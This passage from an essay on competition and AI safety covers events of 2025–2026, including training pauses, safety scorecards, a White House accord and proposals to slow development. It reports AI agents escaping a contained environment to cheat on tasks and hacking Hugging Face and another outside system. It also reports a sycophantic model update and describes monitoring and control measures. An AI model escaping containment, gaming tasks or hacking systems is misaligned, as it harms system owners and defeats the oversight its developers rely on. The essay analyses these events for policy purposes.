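The update made the model less honest, but OpenAI reversed it within days, so it fails the third test. The evidence that it meets the second test is also weak. OpenAI blamed its training and testing, and a company without rivals could also have trained a model to win its users' approval. El and Zou's experiments also leave open whether competition causes the loss of honesty.

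Demand for such a model outlasted the update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. *The New York Times* reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the company faced its strongest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. This evidence shows that competition gave OpenAI a reason to keep users coming back, but it does not show that the company gave up honesty to do so.

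Several American states argue that OpenAI has also put children at risk. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

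The states still have to prove these allegations. Even a ruling that OpenAI misled parents would not by itself show that rivals pushed it to do so. The lawsuits are more useful as evidence of how such losses could be repaired. If the states win large penalties, every company that makes chatbots will have a stronger financial reason to protect children.

### Companies that slowed down

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, which is the strongest evidence that companies do not always give up safety to keep up with rivals. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists among their reasons an incident that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

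OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a model it was developing, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two decisions. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. News coverage, such as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), focused on this pause. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that run had still not gone ahead when the company published its post on 18 August. In the meantime, it tested its safeguards and looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

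Many other tasks also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It previously concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored activity. This is an unusually clear measurement of an alignment tax, and OpenAI accepted it even though no law or agreement made its rivals do the same.

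Anthropic then became the second leading company to disclose that it had temporarily stopped some advanced training over such concerns, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Meta had also disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

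The pauses show that these companies could slow down, at least briefly, despite competition. Two weeks is between 4 and 15 percent of a development cycle, which Lo and Zhao estimate lasts three months to a year. OpenAI had released Astra and a successor by November, so the pause evidently didn't put it out of the race. Companies also had selfish reasons to take the danger seriously, because an agent that breaks into other people's systems can damage its maker's systems and reputation. The danger was also visible and easy to trace. A risk that harmed only outsiders and took years to appear might not have led anyone to pause.

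Companies have also accepted smaller delays and burdens. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download and modify, saying that it needed more time for safety tests, and released it the following month. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without waiting for proof that its new model needed them. The company had to coordinate many busy teams and deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests it had blocked by mistake. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse involving these weapons without something very much like the old policy.

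Rivals have also worked together on safety. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as sycophancy and willingness to help with dangerous requests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. Each company let a direct competitor look for embarrassing flaws. Such testing helps companies know how careful their rivals are, but it slowed them little, so it doesn't show that they would cooperate when a lead was at stake.

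### What independent scorecards show

Individual cases can mislead, because companies publicise their good decisions and journalists look for bad ones. Scorecards compare many companies using the same questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
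|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

These grades rose during a year of intense competition. The other five companies in the index (Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies) did much worse, and none got above a D in December 2025. The index changed its questions between editions, so small changes in a grade may not reflect a change in behaviour, but the gap between the leading three and the rest is too large to explain this way.

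By contrast, the average score on another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies reveal about how they build their models and what effects the models have. It also changed its questions and some of the companies it covered between those dates. Secrecy does not mean a model is dangerous, but it makes danger harder to detect, and companies have a competitive reason to keep their methods secret.

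Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frontier safety policies after Anthropic did, and such policies have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. The evidence up to the end of 2025 doesn't show a general fall in standards. The leading companies were improving slowly from a low base, though most of the others were far behind and companies on average revealed less. These grades all predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, so they can't show whether other companies weakened their policies in response, as Williams and Freund feared.

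The gap between companies matters because of the exceptions for less careful rivals. If a company graded D catches up with the leaders, those exceptions could allow the leaders to lower their safeguards. The industry's average grade would then be a poor measure of the risk.

### Whether one loss led to another

The changes to Anthropic's policy are the best candidate for losses that compounded. In 2024 Anthropic widened the policy's exception for careless rivals, and in 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause. The earlier exceptions made the later change easier to defend. Karnofsky cited them to argue that the policy had never been fully binding, and they were one reason Williams and Freund were not more alarmed.

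But the series could also reflect a single view that Anthropic expressed more openly each time. Karnofsky had favoured exceptions of this kind since 2023. Later revisions also went in both directions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to approve the experts who review its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to share the complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead.

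More worryingly, fast development may have made the dangers of AI harder to measure, which then helped Anthropic justify weaker promises. The company supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. In February 2026 it also reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate junior research jobs at the company, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it gave the ambiguity of its thresholds as one reason for weakening its promises. If rivalry is what makes development so fast, then competition contributed to both the measurement problem and the weaker promises.

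Most of this sequence comes from Anthropic's own account, but the first step is an assumption, because models might have improved faster than the tests even without a race. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards after weakening its promise, and it paused some of its training six months after it stopped promising to pause. If the losses were compounding, the weaker promise should have led to weaker safeguards.

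## The attempt to slow the race in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that they were moving too fast and wanted to slow down together. Competitors in a negative-sum dynamic seldom describe it so openly, so the following months are a test of whether recognising the dynamic helps them leave it. In theory, it could help or make no difference. The two companies in the opening example would keep cutting testing short even after agreeing that it was a mistake. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, each firm would slow down as soon as it believed the other would.

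### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

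Amodei did not ask anyone to stop. By pacing he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
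3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

An open letter in 2023 had asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, but they carried on. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

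But he also said that democracies can slow down only by as much time as their companies lead those in authoritarian states, chiefly China, or Chinese projects will overtake them (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei later put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. The second step alone would therefore gain a year at most, and the rest of the time he wanted would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too.

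Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

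Endorsing an essay required little of the companies, and they had a selfish reason to do it. Members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

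David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Refusing would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that honestly wants a common rule may still refuse to go first, as either company in the opening example would. But slowing down alone would be good evidence that a company was sincere, because it would put itself at a disadvantage.

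Despite the agreement among the chief executives, the industry had split over a coordinated slowdown by 16 September, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thought the main barrier was that few people trusted the AI companies or the safety advocates who had come from inside them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying leading models should have:

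1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
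4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties, no enforcer and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories left open whether some of the measures should eventually become law. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

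The third layer could one day help companies slow down together, because an outside auditor could confirm that each was keeping to a limit. But the signatories did not agree on any limit, and in Gan's model audits do not change the incentive to speed up.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the further problem of who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter standards for them, but it is a good question. With no regulator to assign auditors, the companies will presumably choose and pay their own, as drivers in New York choose the garages that test their cars.

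The commercial race continued on the day of the signing. OpenAI presented products designed to act more independently, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

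### What happened to speed

VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies kept releasing new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. On 29 November Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to restrain. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

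Spending also rose. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Fortune* reported that the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Commitments on that scale make it more expensive to slow down, because the company must pay whether or not it produces a new model. It could still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research.

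On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down in several ways without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a law that would require more of every company. The table compares Anthropic's measures with the proposed law. Details of the measures come from *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

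| | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks | Power to block training when a model would pass a danger threshold without matching safeguards |
| Using a new model to help build the next | Waits 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Release | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Testing by government agencies or by organisations they license |
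| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Every frontier company admits them |

The second row roughly shows how much competition limits a company that is willing to wait. Amodei thinks a wait of two or three months is right for the industry, but Anthropic has so far imposed only two weeks on itself. He called the two-week wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would halve it. But the delay is small compared with the speed-up that METR measured. A company that worked twice as fast as a year earlier, but stopped completely for six weeks, would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. Anthropic is delaying only one stage of training, so its real slowdown is probably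 smaller. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had moved earlier, and these moves might do more for safety than the delay.

A security incident forced OpenAI's pause in August but not this delay, so the delay is better evidence that a company will slow down somewhat before anything goes wrong. Amodei also thinks that caution has benefits that partly make up for the lost speed. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose position also speeds up the field. The only evidence for the effect is his own account. Investors did not punish the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on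 the day he announced it, although one day's price can move for many reasons.

Other leaders repeated their calls for limits on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which capability never gets ahead of safety work. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had come to believe that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

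If mistrust of one another had been the companies' only obstacle to slowing down, September's endorsements should have led several of them to do so at once. VandeHei and Allen reported only one new delay, Anthropic's. Eleven weeks is a short time to negotiate anything, and competitors who agree to restrict their output may break antitrust law unless the government allows it. But by the end of November Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply, which suggests he thought the real race was closer to the opening example, where promises alone are not enough.

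### Keeping dangerous discoveries quiet

Anthropic and OpenAI did act together on one danger. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

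Five days later, the two companies announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

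Rivals can evidently coordinate within days when the danger is specific and a government agency can act as go-between. But keeping a discovery secret is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than building its next model more slowly, so the episode is weak evidence that the two could agree on a pace. Their silence may not protect anyone for long, because if two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

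### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley answered the September essay by arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Trump likewise warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. By early October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. His government still took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is developing AI.

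If American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. By then the Americans have gained nine extra months for safety work, the same length as their original lead, and have no lead left for another slowdown. Export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei wants to keep, might make the lead last longer by slowing Chinese companies directly. The lead would also last longer if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American advances, as late entrants often do, because they would slow down when American companies did.

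Other researchers doubt that China is running the race that Americans describe. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by making rivals less willing to talk and more willing to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was rushing to build superintelligence before the United States, but he feared that American rhetoric might persuade it to start. His evidence predates the acceleration of 2026, however, and the Chinese government could have changed its plans since.

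Chinese officials take some of the same dangers seriously, at least on paper. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, though these rules mostly concern political content. In 2024, a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to safety measures such as testing their models for dangers.

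Practice seems to lag behind these statements. The Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index got poor grades, but so did Meta and xAI. Berkowitz noted that no Chinese company had joined in September's change of heart. However, nobody had yet offered them an agreement to sign.

Much therefore depends on whether China's pace responds to America's. If China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does, Tan's assumption that the rival will certainly deploy is fair, and the United States would fall behind if it slowed by more than its lead. If Chinese leaders are hurrying partly because Americans are, refusing to talk makes the danger worse. The United States could learn which is true by proposing a limit that both sides can verify, and the proposal itself would not reduce its lead. Supporters of this approach include Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement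 to slow AI down, which *AISN #83* described in October (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

A rule that slows every company at once may also keep the leader in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei gave some grounds for suspicion when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

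In November, Sacks made the more specific charge that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which large companies with a single family of models can absorb but which would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. As a made-up example, suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million, and a start-up with several models would have to pay for an audit of each.

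The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and Amodei's outline concentrates on frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify until few safeguards remain.

Sacks's objection applies much better to audits than to speed limits. The cost of audits protects the leader's advantage, but speed limits at the frontier might narrow it. The company whose models are best at helping to build new ones loses the most when it must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for that work. A competitor further behind could use the time to catch up, unless the law made it wait too.

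In September Sacks said that a failure to slow down voluntarily would show the whole appeal to be a bid for regulatory capture. By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down a little, but he still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. His point about fixed costs doesn't depend on motives, so Congress would have to deal with it even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

### Prospects for a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the first laws may well address those subjects rather than the pace of AI development.

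*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the elections had made strong AI legislation much more likely. The president, who prefers that AI companies police themselves, would still have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Anthropic plans to begin training its next models in the month the new Congress meets, unless it decides that its safety work needs more time.
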